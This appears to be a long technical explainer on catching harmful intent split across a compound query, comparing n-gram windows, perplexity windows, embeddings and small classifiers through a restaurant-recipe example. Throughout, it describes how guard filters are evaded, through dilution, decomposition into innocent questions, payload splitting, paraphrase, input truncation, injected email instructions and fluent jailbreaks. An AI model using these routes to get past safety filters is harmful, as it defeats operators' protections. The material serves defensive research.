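# Detecting harmful intent split across a compound query with sliding-window n-gram checks and small intent classifiers

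## What a compound query can hide, and what the two checks look for

A compound query is a single message in which a user asks a language model for several things. Most compound queries are ordinary, such as a request for a translation, a corrected formula and a date. But they can also contain a request that the model's operator would refuse. That request may appear in full among harmless ones, or it may be split across several questions that each look harmless alone.

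Two checks that need little compute could catch such messages. A sliding-window n-gram check moves a fixed-length window along the text and, at each position, compares the n-grams inside it with a list of forbidden ones. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, characters or tokens (the word pieces that language models process). A small intent classifier is a model much smaller than the one it protects, trained to score text for harmful intent.

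### The filter in front of the model

Both checks usually run before the large model receives anything. They score the user's message, and the application then passes it on, blocks it or escalates it to a slower, more careful check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the vendor Astroware AI, describes a typical arrangement of guard models, which are language models tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A model with 0.8 billion parameters labels every request, a model with 4 billion handles the borderline ones, and human reviewers handle whatever remains uncertain.

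Escalating a flagged query is better than blocking it, because blocking on a quick check alone annoys people who meant no harm. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that putting an OpenAI classifier in front of the model significantly raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The paper recommends using such a classifier to trigger further scrutiny instead of a refusal.

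### One recipe, three ways of asking

Suppose a restaurant company runs an assistant that can search the kitchen manual. Staff and guests may ask it nearly anything, but it must not reveal the recipe for the house sauce.

**An embedded request** is a complete harmful request among harmless parts. For example, a user asks for a translation of a menu, a spreadsheet formula and the recipe for the house sauce. The recipe clause contains everything the filter needs, but a score for the whole message may mostly reflect the menu and the spreadsheet. Dilution means adding harmless parts so that the harmful ones make up a smaller share of the text. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of requests that combine text with other media to generate video with sound, two guards both missed more harmful requests when the harmful evidence had harmless context around it than when every medium was harmful.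 Those were single requests but not text alone, so the result suggests, but does not show, that the same could happen in the sauce example.

**Distributed intent** is a harmful aim that the parts of a query serve together but that no single part expresses. Here the user asks what is in the red jar, in what ratio the kitchen mixes it, and how long the cooks heat it. The words "recipe" and "sauce" never appear. Each question also has an innocent reading, since a guest with a nut allergy would want to know the ingredients and a new cook has to know the heating time. Searching for a harmful clause doesn't help here because no clause is harmful on its own.

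**Broken-up wording** splits a forbidden phrase into pieces and leaves the model to join them. The user still explicitly asks for the recipe, but the phrase never appears intact. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of guard models, lists this as payload splitting, where each piece escapes detection but a language model can put the pieces back together. It is easy to confuse with distributed intent, which also involves pieces. Joining the pieces distinguishes the two, because the fragments of "house sauce recipe" form an explicit request, while the three questions about the jar remain ordinary in any arrangement.

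A real message can combine distributed intent with dilution, as when a user puts the three jar questions among ten others about opening hours.

### A formal definition of distributed intent

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a compact definition. Let h be a harmful or disallowed aim, and let q₁, …, qₖ be the parts into which the user splits it. The split must meet two conditions:

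⋃ᵢ qᵢ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The sign ⊨ means "can accomplish", so the definition requires that the parts together can accomplish the aim and that no part can accomplish it alone. Pramod and colleagues wrote it for sub-requests that a user sends one after another to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The definition applies unchanged to the parts of one compound query because neither condition depends on the order of the parts or the gaps between messages.

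In the sauce case, h is learning enough to cook the sauce. Knowing what is in the jar is not enough without the ratio, and a heating time is useless without knowing what to heat.

The definition requires only that no single part be enough, so a smaller group of parts may be. A decent cook might manage with the contents and the ratio and guess the heating time, in which case a check has to connect only those two parts. This matters for long messages, because a check may not need to connect every part to recognise the aim. The split requests that Pramod and colleagues reused in their benchmark have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

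Pramod and colleagues' definition also doesn't depend on the filter. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the filter in its definition of the same kind of attack: every fragment passes a safety check when checked on its own, and the model's answers to all the fragments together contain enough to achieve the aim. Under that definition, a company could make the jar questions stop counting as an attack by installing a filter that blocks every mention of the red jar, though the allergic guest would then get no answer. The questions would still count under Pramod and colleagues' definition, which makes it more convenient for comparing filters, because the set of harmful cases stays the same while the filters change. *TwinGate*'s definition adds attention to the answers. A recipe is disclosed in the replies, but a filter on the incoming message has to run before any reply exists.

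Both definitions assume a list of forbidden aims. A query's structure alone does not prove harmful intent, since a cook in training may need the same three facts for a legitimate reason. Pramod and colleagues concede that nobody can write the full list in advance.

### One message and many

Most research on distributed intent concerns requests spread over several messages. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* makes the common criticism that existing safety training detects harm only in the immediate prompt, and proposes a lightweight external monitor that follows the conversation. That criticism does not apply to a compound query, because the immediate prompt contains the whole request.

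A compound query arrives with all its parts together, from one sender, so a defender avoids several hard problems that arise when a request is spread over separate messages. Sun and colleagues consider traffic without names or session numbers, in which the fragments of one request are scattered among other people's. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, point out that when a request is spread over separate sessions, the defender must find the earlier questions that belong with the current one before classifying the request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) shows that even within a known user's history, harmless messages can push the earlier harmful steps out of a detector that keeps only the most recent messages.

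Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by which text it receives, when it scores that text, and how it computes the score. When a filter receives a whole compound query, the first two choices are mostly settled, so the difficulty lies in how the filter reads and scores the text.

The nearest measurement to a compound query comes from *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each divided into steps. The paper tested four guard models from 2024 and 2025 on the first step of each task alone and on all the steps joined into one input. Given only the first step, no model flagged more than 5 percent of the tasks. The joined input contained the complete harmful plan, yet Llama Guard 3 flagged only 27 percent of the tasks and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15 and 17 percent. The largest Qwen3Guard has more than ten times the parameters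 of the smallest and did no better, which the paper attributes to the guards' training data. The steps were meant for agents and for separate turns, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how guards would handle a list of questions.

Liao and colleagues got much better results with a different prompt. They gave general language models one question together with five others from the same hidden aim, and asked the models to name the task the questions most likely served before giving a verdict. The models then recognised between 62 and 78 percent of the harmful aims. The questions again came from separate messages. The two experiments use different tasks and models, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of the instruction. It fits the view that a guard has to be made to consider the parts jointly, and that placing them side by side is not enough.

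The advantage of having all the text applies only to messages that fit within the guard model's input limit. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, most guard models accept 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and an application that cuts longer messages to fit leaves the removed text unchecked. A user who pastes in a long document before asking for the recipe may push the request into the part that is removed. The problem of lost context then returns, even within a single message.

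### Where the two checks come from

The proposals for n-gram matching come from a related problem, protecting a known secret text. Operators give their assistants a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, and some users try to extract it. *PSM* (2025) compares its own defence with a 2023 filter that suppresses any reply sharing five consecutive words with the secret prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar filter that withholds a reply if it contains the whole secret text or repeats a chunk of it longer than a set threshold.

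The sauce recipe is this kind of text. The company can load the page from the kitchen manual into the filter and block replies that reproduce it. This works even if the user splits the question, as long as the assistant quotes the manual. However, *PSM* notes that exact matching fails once the user requests a paraphrase or a translation.

The same check can be adapted to the user's message, but the message does not contain the recipe, so the company must write a list of forbidden phrasings, such as "recipe for the house sauce". The check will find only those phrasings. This works for the embedded request, but the three jar questions contain nothing to match unless the company is willing to forbid "the red jar".

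Other filters use a window to measure something different. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early filter that computes perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, for a whole prompt and for segments of it. *Broken-Token* (2025) counts characters per token, and in one example it slides a five-token window along a harmless text that contains a disguised passage. Odd spellings break into many short tokens, so the count drops where the disguise begins. A short window keeps the surrounding text from hiding the drop in the average. This check detects broken-up wording regardless of what the words mean.

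Small intent classifiers have more direct precedents. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), of the vendor Javelin, proposed models of about 400 million parameters for detecting malicious intent, small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, fine-tunes a language model as an input classifier and places the entire input inside a template that describes the task. A forum post, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, suggests screening each prompt first with a separate model, and claims that this blocked at least 99.5 percent of altered copies of known jailbreak prompts. Each of those prompts contained a complete harmful request, so the figure is little evidence of how well the method detects distributed intent.

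In these proposals, "intent" means that the score should depend on what the user wants, not on which words occur. For every harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* adds a harmless twin to its training data that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the purpose. A harmless case built to resemble a harmful one is called a benign control. In the sauce case, the allergic guest's question about the jar is a benign control.

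The two methods can be combined. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes running its classifier over overlapping windows of a long message and flagging the message if any window looks unsafe. The reasoning is sound for a recipe request buried in filler. It is weaker for the paper's other claim, that the method catches harmful requests spread across a text so that each region looks safe. The classifier judges each window separately, so the jar questions can trigger a flag only if enough of them fall inside the same window.

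### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Judging any of these filters takes three measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a check scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every harmful case above every harmless one gives an AUC of 1.

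Suppose a classifier scores nine messages to the restaurant's assistant between 0 and 1. Four messages seek the recipe and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with the lowest score going to the message containing the three jar questions. The other five are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, with the highest score going to the message from the guest with the nut allergy. The company picks a threshold and flags every message that scores above it.

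| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The AUC is the share of the 20 harmful-harmless message pairs in which the harmful message scores higher. The harmful messages at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five harmless ones, the message at 0.6 outscores four, and the jar questions at 0.3 outscore three, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the company chooses, it is useful for comparing classifiers but doesn't help predict how many guests will complain. An n-gram check that outputs only yes or no has a single recall and a single false positive rate, so it needs a score, such as the number of matches, before its AUC is meaningful.

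Recall means little without a false positive rate, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10 percent, reasoning that an operator can stop or review only a small part of its harmless traffic. In the example, that limit requires a threshold of 0.7 or higher, where recall is at most 50 percent because the filter lets the jar questions through.

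## Setting up a sliding-window n-gram check, and what it can match

An n-gram check starts from a written list of forbidden phrases. Once the restaurant company has that list, the procedure has five steps:

1. Normalise the message: convert it to lower case, remove punctuation, reduce repeated spaces to one, and replace look-alike characters with plain letters.
2. Normalise the reference phrases in the same way.
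3. Cut every phrase, and every window of the message, into n-grams.
4. For each window, compute the share of each phrase's n-grams that occur in it.
5. Flag the message if any share exceeds a threshold.

Write G(p) for the set of n-grams in a phrase p and G(W) for the set in a window W. The score in step 4 is then

share(p, W) = |G(p) ∩ G(W)| / |G(p)|.

A phrase of m words has m − n + 1 n-grams. "Recipe for the house sauce" has five words, so with n = 3 it has three n-grams: "recipe for the", "for the house" and "the house sauce". Here is how five short messages score against that phrase when each message fits inside a single window.

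| Message | Three-word n-grams found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translate this menu, write a formula for the weekly total, and give me the recipe for the house sauce. | all three | 100% |
| What is in the red jar? In what ratio does the kitchen mix it? How long do the cooks heat it? | none | 0% |
| Is the recipe for the house sauce gluten-free? | all three | 100% |
| Send me the house sauce recipe. | "the house sauce" | 33% |
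| Please give me the recipe for your house sauce. | none | 0% |

The check finds the embedded request whatever surrounds it, because the denominator counts only the phrase's own n-grams. With a symmetric measure such as Jaccard similarity, surrounding text would lower the score, because Jaccard divides the shared n-grams by all the n-grams in either text. A 50-word window has up to 48 three-word n-grams, so a complete match with the phrase's three n-grams would score only 3/48, or about 6 percent.

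The distributed version of the request scores zero, and the harmless question about gluten scores as high as the real request, so no threshold can separate those two. The company could try a longer phrase, "give me the recipe for the house sauce", which has six three-word n-grams. The gluten question contains four of them, but so does "What is the recipe for the house sauce?", so the two messages tie again. They differ in the words around the phrase, which the list does not cover.

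### Borrowing from the search for leaked test questions

Most practical knowledge about n-gram overlap comes from checking whether the questions in a public test also appear in a language model's training data. Developers need to know this because the model may have memorised the questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes direct string comparison as the usual method, commonly in the form of n-gram matching. In a check for harmful queries, the forbidden phrase takes the place of the test question, and the user's message takes the place of the training data.

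*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large text collections, computes the same kind of share. It cuts each test question into 50-character substrings, one starting at each word, and finds the percentage that occur in the collection. It labels the question clean below 20 percent, suspicious from 20 to 80 percent, and dirty from 80 percent upwards. A filter could escalate queries in the middle band and block only those in the top one.

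These settings don't work for short phrases. "Recipe for the house sauce" is 26 characters long, so it contains no 50-character substring. A phrase with three n-grams can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so thresholds of 70 and 99 percent give the same result. Settings like these suit the other use of the check, comparing the assistant's replies with a whole page of the kitchen manual.

Speed is rarely a problem. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), a comparison of overlap measures, turns every n-gram into a number with a rolling hash. If the tokens have numerical codes t₁, t₂, … and b is a fixed base, the hash of the n-gram starting at token i leads directly to the next one:

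Hᵢ₊₁ = (Hᵢ − tᵢ·bⁿ⁻¹)·b + tᵢ₊ₙ, with all values taken modulo a large number.

The program removes the oldest token, adds the newest and looks up the result in a table of forbidden hashes. The work per token is the same for any n. Different n-grams can occasionally share a hash, so the program should compare the actual words before it reports a match.

A filter can score matches by counting n-grams or tokens. In an example from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, two separate eight-token matches count as 2 n-grams or 16 tokens. One unbroken 16-token match would contain nine n-grams but the same 16 tokens. Counting n-grams therefore scores long unbroken copying higher than the same amount of text copied in pieces, while counting tokens scores them equally. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which measures how much of a person's essay came from a chatbot, computes three scores and keeps the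 highest: one for short shared phrases found with a sliding window, one for the longest single paste, and one for total overlap even if the writer shuffled the pieces. In a filter, keeping the highest score raises recall, but any one of the three measures can then cause a false alarm by itself.

Some matches are also stronger evidence than others. Many guests type "recipe for the" while asking about something else, whereas "the house sauce" is more specific. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, weights each n-gram by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is high for n-grams that occur in few documents. Suppose that among 1,000 past messages to the restaurant, "recipe for the" occurs in 100, "for the house" in 50 and "the house sauce" in 10. With the weight ln(1,000/number of messages), the three n-grams weigh 2.3, 3.0 and 4.6. "Send me the house sauce recipe" then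 scores 4.6/9.9, or 46 percent, and a guest who wants "a recipe for the bread" scores 23 percent. Both scored 33 percent without weights. A linear classifier on n-gram features would instead learn such weights from labelled messages. The gluten question scores 100 percent under any weighting, because it contains every n-gram in the phrase.

### Choosing n, and words or characters

With a small n, the check can match a reworded phrase, but it ignores word order. Raising n makes word order count, but the check then misses a phrase when the user changes one word. The table compares three messages with the same reference phrase. The first is the embedded request from before, and the second is "Please give me the recipe for your house sauce." The third is harmless: "Does the house wine suit a cream sauce, and do you have a recipe for bread?"

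| n | N-grams in the phrase | Embedded request | "your house sauce" | Wine and bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The reworded request and the wine question score the same at every n, so tuning n will not separate them. The company would have to add "recipe for your house sauce" to the list. The length of each reference phrase also limits n, because a phrase with fewer than n words has no n-grams and can never match.

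A larger n makes accidental matches rarer but doesn't rule them out. Zhang and colleagues found a 14-word overlap between a law-school admission test and a large training collection, but the shared words were only the standard opening of a question. Restaurant messages also have stock phrases, and a forbidden phrase that contains one will partly match harmless messages unless n is greater than the number of words in the stock phrase.

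Another way to tolerate rewording is to keep a larger n and allow some misses. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* finds a seed, an exact match of eight tokens, then extends it in both directions while allowing a set number of mismatched tokens. The tool in *Olmo 3* works similarly, moving outwards from an initial hit and dropping a candidate after 11 misses. Both settings are for long texts. For a five-word phrase, a two-word seed and one permitted mismatch would make more sense. In "recipe for your house sauce", the seed "recipe for" matches, "your" is the one permitted mismatch, and "house sauce" brings the match to four words out of five. The wine question contains the same seed, but "bread" ends the sentence and nothing after the seed matches. In this example, the tolerance separates the two messages that tied in the table.

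Character n-grams help mainly with spelling. Suppose a user types "recipe for the hosue sauce". The misspelled word appears in two of the three word n-grams, so the share of matching n-grams falls to 33 percent. The same phrase has 22 five-character n-grams, counting spaces, and the two swapped letters affect only six of them, so 16/22, or 73 percent, still match. Plurals and missing hyphens have a similarly small effect. However, short character n-grams also occur inside unrelated words, so they need a higher threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that most developers compare tokens, while OpenAI compared characters when it tested GPT-4 for overlap.

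### The coverage rule and the number of windows

A phrase that crosses the edge of a window loses some of its n-grams, so neighbouring windows need to overlap. The amount of overlap determines the longest passage that will always fit whole in one window.

Let windows of w tokens start at tokens 1, 1 + s, 1 + 2s and so on, where s is the stride, and take any span of m tokens in the message. The last window to start at or before the span starts at most s − 1 tokens ahead of it. In that worst case the window has w − (s − 1) tokens left, so the span fits if

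m ≤ w − s + 1.

With w = 50 and s = 25, every span of up to 26 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. A span of 27 tokens may be cut off in every window. For example, no window contains all of tokens 25 to 51, because the first window ends at token 50 and the second starts at token 26.

For a message of N tokens, with N at least as large as w, the number of windows is

1 + ⌈(N − w)/s⌉,

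where the brackets mean rounding up. A 500-token query with the same settings needs 1 + 450/25 = 19 windows. If the division leaves a remainder, the program should move the last window back so that it ends with the message. Otherwise the final words, where a user may well have put the request, could go unchecked.

| Window | Stride | Longest span certain to fit | Windows for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
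| 50 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 26 | 19 |
| 50 | 10 | 41 | 46 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 451 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 4 |

Windows that do not overlap are guaranteed to capture only single tokens whole, since a boundary can split any longer phrase. A stride of 1 gives the best coverage but produces the most windows. For n-gram matching, the extra windows add little computation because the program hashes each n-gram once and reuses the result. The coverage rule also applies to a classifier that scores a message window by window, as *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes, but each window requires another run of the model. More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm.

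The rule ensures that the check compares the complete passage with the list wherever the passage appears, but not that anything on the list will match.

### What a larger window can and cannot add

The three jar questions total 21 words. Counting each word as one token, they fit in a 50-token window when the user asks them one after another. If the user puts five eight-word questions about opening hours between the first and second jar questions, and five more between the second and third, the span grows to 101 tokens. A 50-token window is then too short, but a 200-token window with a stride of 100 is certain to contain the span.

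If the list contains only "recipe for the house sauce", the score is zero for a window of any size, even one that holds all the questions, because none of the phrase's n-grams occurs in the message. A larger window helps if the company lists fragments of each question, such as "in the red jar", "ratio does the kitchen" and "do the cooks heat", and flags only messages where all three occur in one window. That rule would catch this message, but it would miss a user who writes "the crimson pot" or asks for proportions instead of a ratio. It would also flag the cook in training who asks the same three questions for work.

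Larger windows also let unrelated matches accumulate. A guest might ask for a recipe for the bread, then about the dress code for the house party, and finally whether the house sauce contains nuts. One large window would contain "recipe for the", "for the house" and "the house sauce", which is all three n-grams and a share of 100 percent. Smaller windows would keep the questions separate, so for ordinary phrase matching the window should be only somewhat longer than the longest phrase on the list. Large windows make sense only for rules that look for several phrases together.

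Paraphrases and translations get past n-gram matching on the user's message just as they do on the assistant's replies, and Zhang and colleagues add that summaries do too. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) make the same case against using keyword filters and other surface cues to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that the application's owner never intended. They point out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction, fragment it or mix it with legitimate tasks. The hardest level of their benchmark puts several tasks into a single input, much like a compound query with an embedded request.

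Wang and colleagues propose comparing tasks instead of wording, because every injection, whatever its form, adds a task the owner did not authorise. That works well for an application with one job, such as translation, where a request for a recipe is out of place. The restaurant's assistant has more than one job, and each jar question is an authorised task by itself. Comparing tasks would therefore help more with an embedded request than with distributed intent.

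### Matching by embedding similarity

A sentence encoder is a model that computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match on a scale from −1 to 1. The program still slides a window over the query, but it compares each window's embedding with that of each reference phrase. "How do you make your signature sauce?" shares no three-word n-gram with "recipe for the house sauce", but a good encoder should place the two close together.

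Dilution is a problem again with this method because the encoder produces one embedding for the whole window. If forty words about spreadsheets surround a recipe request, the embedding will partly reflect the spreadsheets. Short windows, or windows that follow sentence boundaries, reduce dilution. The gluten question is also still a problem because it is close in meaning to the forbidden phrase.

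Distributed intent needs more than an ordinary encoder. "What is in the red jar?" resembles other questions about jars, and nothing in its meaning points to a recipe. Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder to put questions close together when they serve the same hidden aim. Each training batch contains several aims and two questions from each. For the pair xᵢ and xᵢ′, which belong to aim i, the training minimises

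L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(s(xᵢ, xᵢ′)/τ) / Zᵢ],

where B is the number of aims in the batch, s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant that controls how sharply differences count, and Zᵢ is a normalising term that covers the competing questions. The loss falls as questions from the same aim move closer together relative to the others. To keep the encoder from relying on shared wording, Liao and colleagues trained it on several rewrites of each question. They then tested it on aims it had not encountered, with questions that another language model had reworded.

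The encoder only finds related questions across separate sessions, and a second monitor judges them. A compound query does not need that search, because its parts are already in one message. The similarity score could still help as a sign that those parts serve one aim, but Liao and colleagues did not measure that use. The score would also be high for the cook in training, whose three questions are just as closely related.

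### Origin tracing, a case where the wording is known

Window matching works very well when the program has the exact text to look for. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) use it in IntentGuard, a defence they describe in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. IntentGuard protects agents that read outside material, such as emails and web pages, that may contain hidden instructions. Suppose the restaurant's assistant summarises an email from a supplier, and one sentence in the email is an instruction to send back the sauce recipe.

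IntentGuard first makes the model write out every instruction it intends to follow. A step called origin tracing then locates each one in the input. If an instruction came from the supplier's email, the system either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

For an instruction of length L, the window is L/2 and the stride is L/8. A 16-word instruction gives a window of eight words and a stride of two, so by the coverage rule any run of up to seven words fits entirely within at least one window. Because no window can hold the entire instruction, the program marks every window whose similarity to the instruction is at least 0.7 and joins the marked windows into one passage.

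The similarity measure is the token set ratio, which compares the unique words in two strings, regardless of order. It gives the full score when the longer text contains every word in the shorter one. By contrast, the share of the instruction's words found in a window could hardly exceed 0.5, because each window is only half as long as the instruction.

Kang and colleagues varied the window between 0.3 and 0.7 of the instruction's length and the threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the traced passage and the true one, divided by the total text the two cover. Accuracy was between 0.97 and 0.99 in all nine combinations. They also tried replacing word matching with a commercial embedding model. Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 9.2 percent of the time under word matching and 9.4 percent under embeddings, while tracing took 0.075 seconds instead of 0.274.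 Results were equally close with a second model.

The embeddings added nothing because the model had just repeated the instruction in nearly the same words. IntentGuard therefore gets a new, nearly exact reference phrase for every instruction, which a company that writes its list in advance does not have. The tracing also depends on the model listing the instructions it follows. In one test with Qwen3-32B under attack, the model carried out 10.9 percent of all instructions without listing them, so origin tracing had no phrase to search for.

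These measurements come from agents reading outside text, not from compound queries. IntentGuard trusts the user's own message, so it would let the recipe request through if the user sent it. A filter could still use IntentGuard's tracing step to show a reviewer which words in a long message triggered an alarm. For the three jar questions, tracing would identify the questions but not their purpose.

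### Windowed perplexity, an older use of the window

Some early filters slid a window along the prompt without any list of phrases. They measured perplexity, and so looked for text that a language model finds improbable. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) gives the formula for a window of L tokens starting at token j:

PPLⱼ = exp(−(1/L) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = j to j + L − 1.

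The filter flags the prompt if any window's value exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message to the restaurant has 90 ordinary tokens about the menu, with an average negative log-probability of 3, and 10 tokens of random characters, with an average of 9. The average over the whole message is 3.6, a perplexity of about 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary text alone. A ten-token window over the random characters has a perplexity of about 8,100.

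Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this filter on prompts that ended in 20 tokens of machine-optimised gibberish, using adjacent ten-token chunks as windows. Any passage of at least w + s − 1 tokens, here 19, must contain one complete chunk, by the same reasoning as the coverage rule. The filter caught all of these prompts on all five models tested. It also flagged about 9 percent of ordinary instructions on average, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to block outright.

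The filter's threshold was set at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of them would trigger it. A request like "Give me the recipe for the house sauce" is therefore supposed to pass the filter, and the model's training has to handle it.

Later tests found the same division between odd and fluent text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The filter detected 69 to 75 percent of the attacks that contained unreadable tokens and none of the attacks from two methods that produce readable text. A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detections and false alarms. Code, web addresses and mathematics also naturally have high perplexity, according to the paper. A long spreadsheet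 formula pasted into the embedded request would therefore be more likely to trigger the filter than the recipe clause would.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a filter with a ten-token window on fluent prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records, but these came from only 100 prompts, combined with six models and five thresholds. The prompts were no more improbable than ordinary text, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch them without also rejecting most harmless messages.

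All three tests used single prompts or emails, not compound queries with distributed intent. The result should carry over, because the jar questions are short, common English sentences with nothing improbable in them. A perplexity window is worth running against disguised spellings and other broken-up wording that produces odd tokens. It can also run over a user's earlier messages, but fluent questions will look just as ordinary there.

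## Choosing a small intent classifier and the text it scores

An n-gram list covers only the phrasings somebody thought to write down. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can flag a request for the sauce recipe even when its wording isn't on the list. The company has to choose a type of classifier, then decide whether to give it the whole query, one part at a time, or overlapping segments.

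### Four kinds of classifier

Three of the four kinds of classifier in the table take only text as input, so the company can run them on its own machines whatever model the assistant uses. The fourth, an activation classifier, adds the least computation, but it uses the protected model's internal states as input, so it cannot run without that model.

| Kind | What it reads | Size | Runs without the protected model |
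|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Weighted word counts | One weight per word or phrase | Yes, on an ordinary processor |
| Small encoder | Text up to a fixed length | Up to several hundred million parameters | Yes |
| Guard model | Text, often with a written policy | Roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters | Yes, usually on a graphics card |
| Activation classifier | Internal states of the protected model | 288 parameters in one case, plus stored directions | No |

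Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, describe a typical linear classifier. The program converts the message to lower case, removes punctuation, numbers and common function words, and reduces each remaining word to its dictionary form. The three jar questions shrink to "red jar ratio kitchen mix long cook heat". Each word then gets a TF-IDF value, which is its count in the message multiplied by the inverse document frequency described earlier. The classifier computes

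score = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the TF-IDF value of word j, wⱼ is a weight learned in training and b is a constant. A message with a positive score counts as an attack. To find the weights, Rao and colleagues used a support vector machine, a method that puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

The paper's collection of 30,937 prompts has 10,136 harmless prompts, 2,100 prompt injections and 18,701 jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules. On a held-out test set, the classifier blocked 96.5 percent of the attacks and about 13 percent of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a restaurant that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day would have about 130 of them blocked. The 96.5 percent is the share of attacks blocked because the results table treats harmless prompts as the positive class, but the paper's text presents it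 as evidence that harmless prompts rarely get blocked.

Rao and colleagues also tested ShieldGemma, a guard model with about 2 billion parameters, which blocked fewer than 5 percent of the same attacks. The linear classifier had an advantage because it was trained on more than 28,000 prompts from the same collection. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training data resembling the traffic can help than that one kind of model is better. The attacks were also complete within a single prompt, and many used telltale language, such as orders to override earlier instructions, that a polite request for the sauce recipe lacks. The company would have to train its own version on messages from its guests and staff.

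Because the score is a sum over words, a linear classifier can combine evidence from different parts of a compound query. "Jar", "ratio" and "heat" could each add a little and together pass the threshold. But unrelated text can dilute this evidence, because many TF-IDF programs scale each message's values to unit length. Suppose the eight words from the jar questions are equally rare, their learned weights sum to 4, and b is −1. After scaling, each word has the value 1/√8, so the score is 4/√8 − 1, or about 0.41, and the classifier flags the message. If the user adds questions with 24 new words that are equally rare but have zero weight, the score falls to 4/√32 − 1, or about −0.29, and the message passes. The classifier still flags a cook in training who asks only the three jar questions, because that message scores 0.41.

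A small encoder processes each word in the context of the others, so it has a better chance of learning that a question about gluten in the house sauce differs from a request for the recipe. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is one such model. A company considering a small encoder should check the model card for its maximum input length and for what its developers trained it to detect. A model trained to detect attempts to override an assistant's rules is not trained to flag the jar questions, or even a plainly worded request for the recipe.

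Rao and colleagues tested two ready-made neural classifiers, one for toxic language and one for jailbreaks, neither of them trained on the paper's dataset. Together the classifiers blocked 51 percent of the attacks and 5.5 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding the linear classifier and a database of known attacks raised the share of attacks blocked to 96.5 percent, no more than the linear classifier blocked alone.

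A guard model brings much more general knowledge, and its operator can often describe the forbidden aim in a written policy. It also needs more hardware. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, put the memory for a guard with 7 billion parameters at about 14 gigabytes. They compared four guards on eight public test sets using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

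F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Mohammad and Bayazıt computed it separately for the harmful and harmless classes, then averaged the two. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages over the eight sets were 71.4 for MD-Judge, 78.0 for a guard from the Aegis project and 84.4 for a ShieldGemma model. They report 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, but the eight scores in their table average 90.3.

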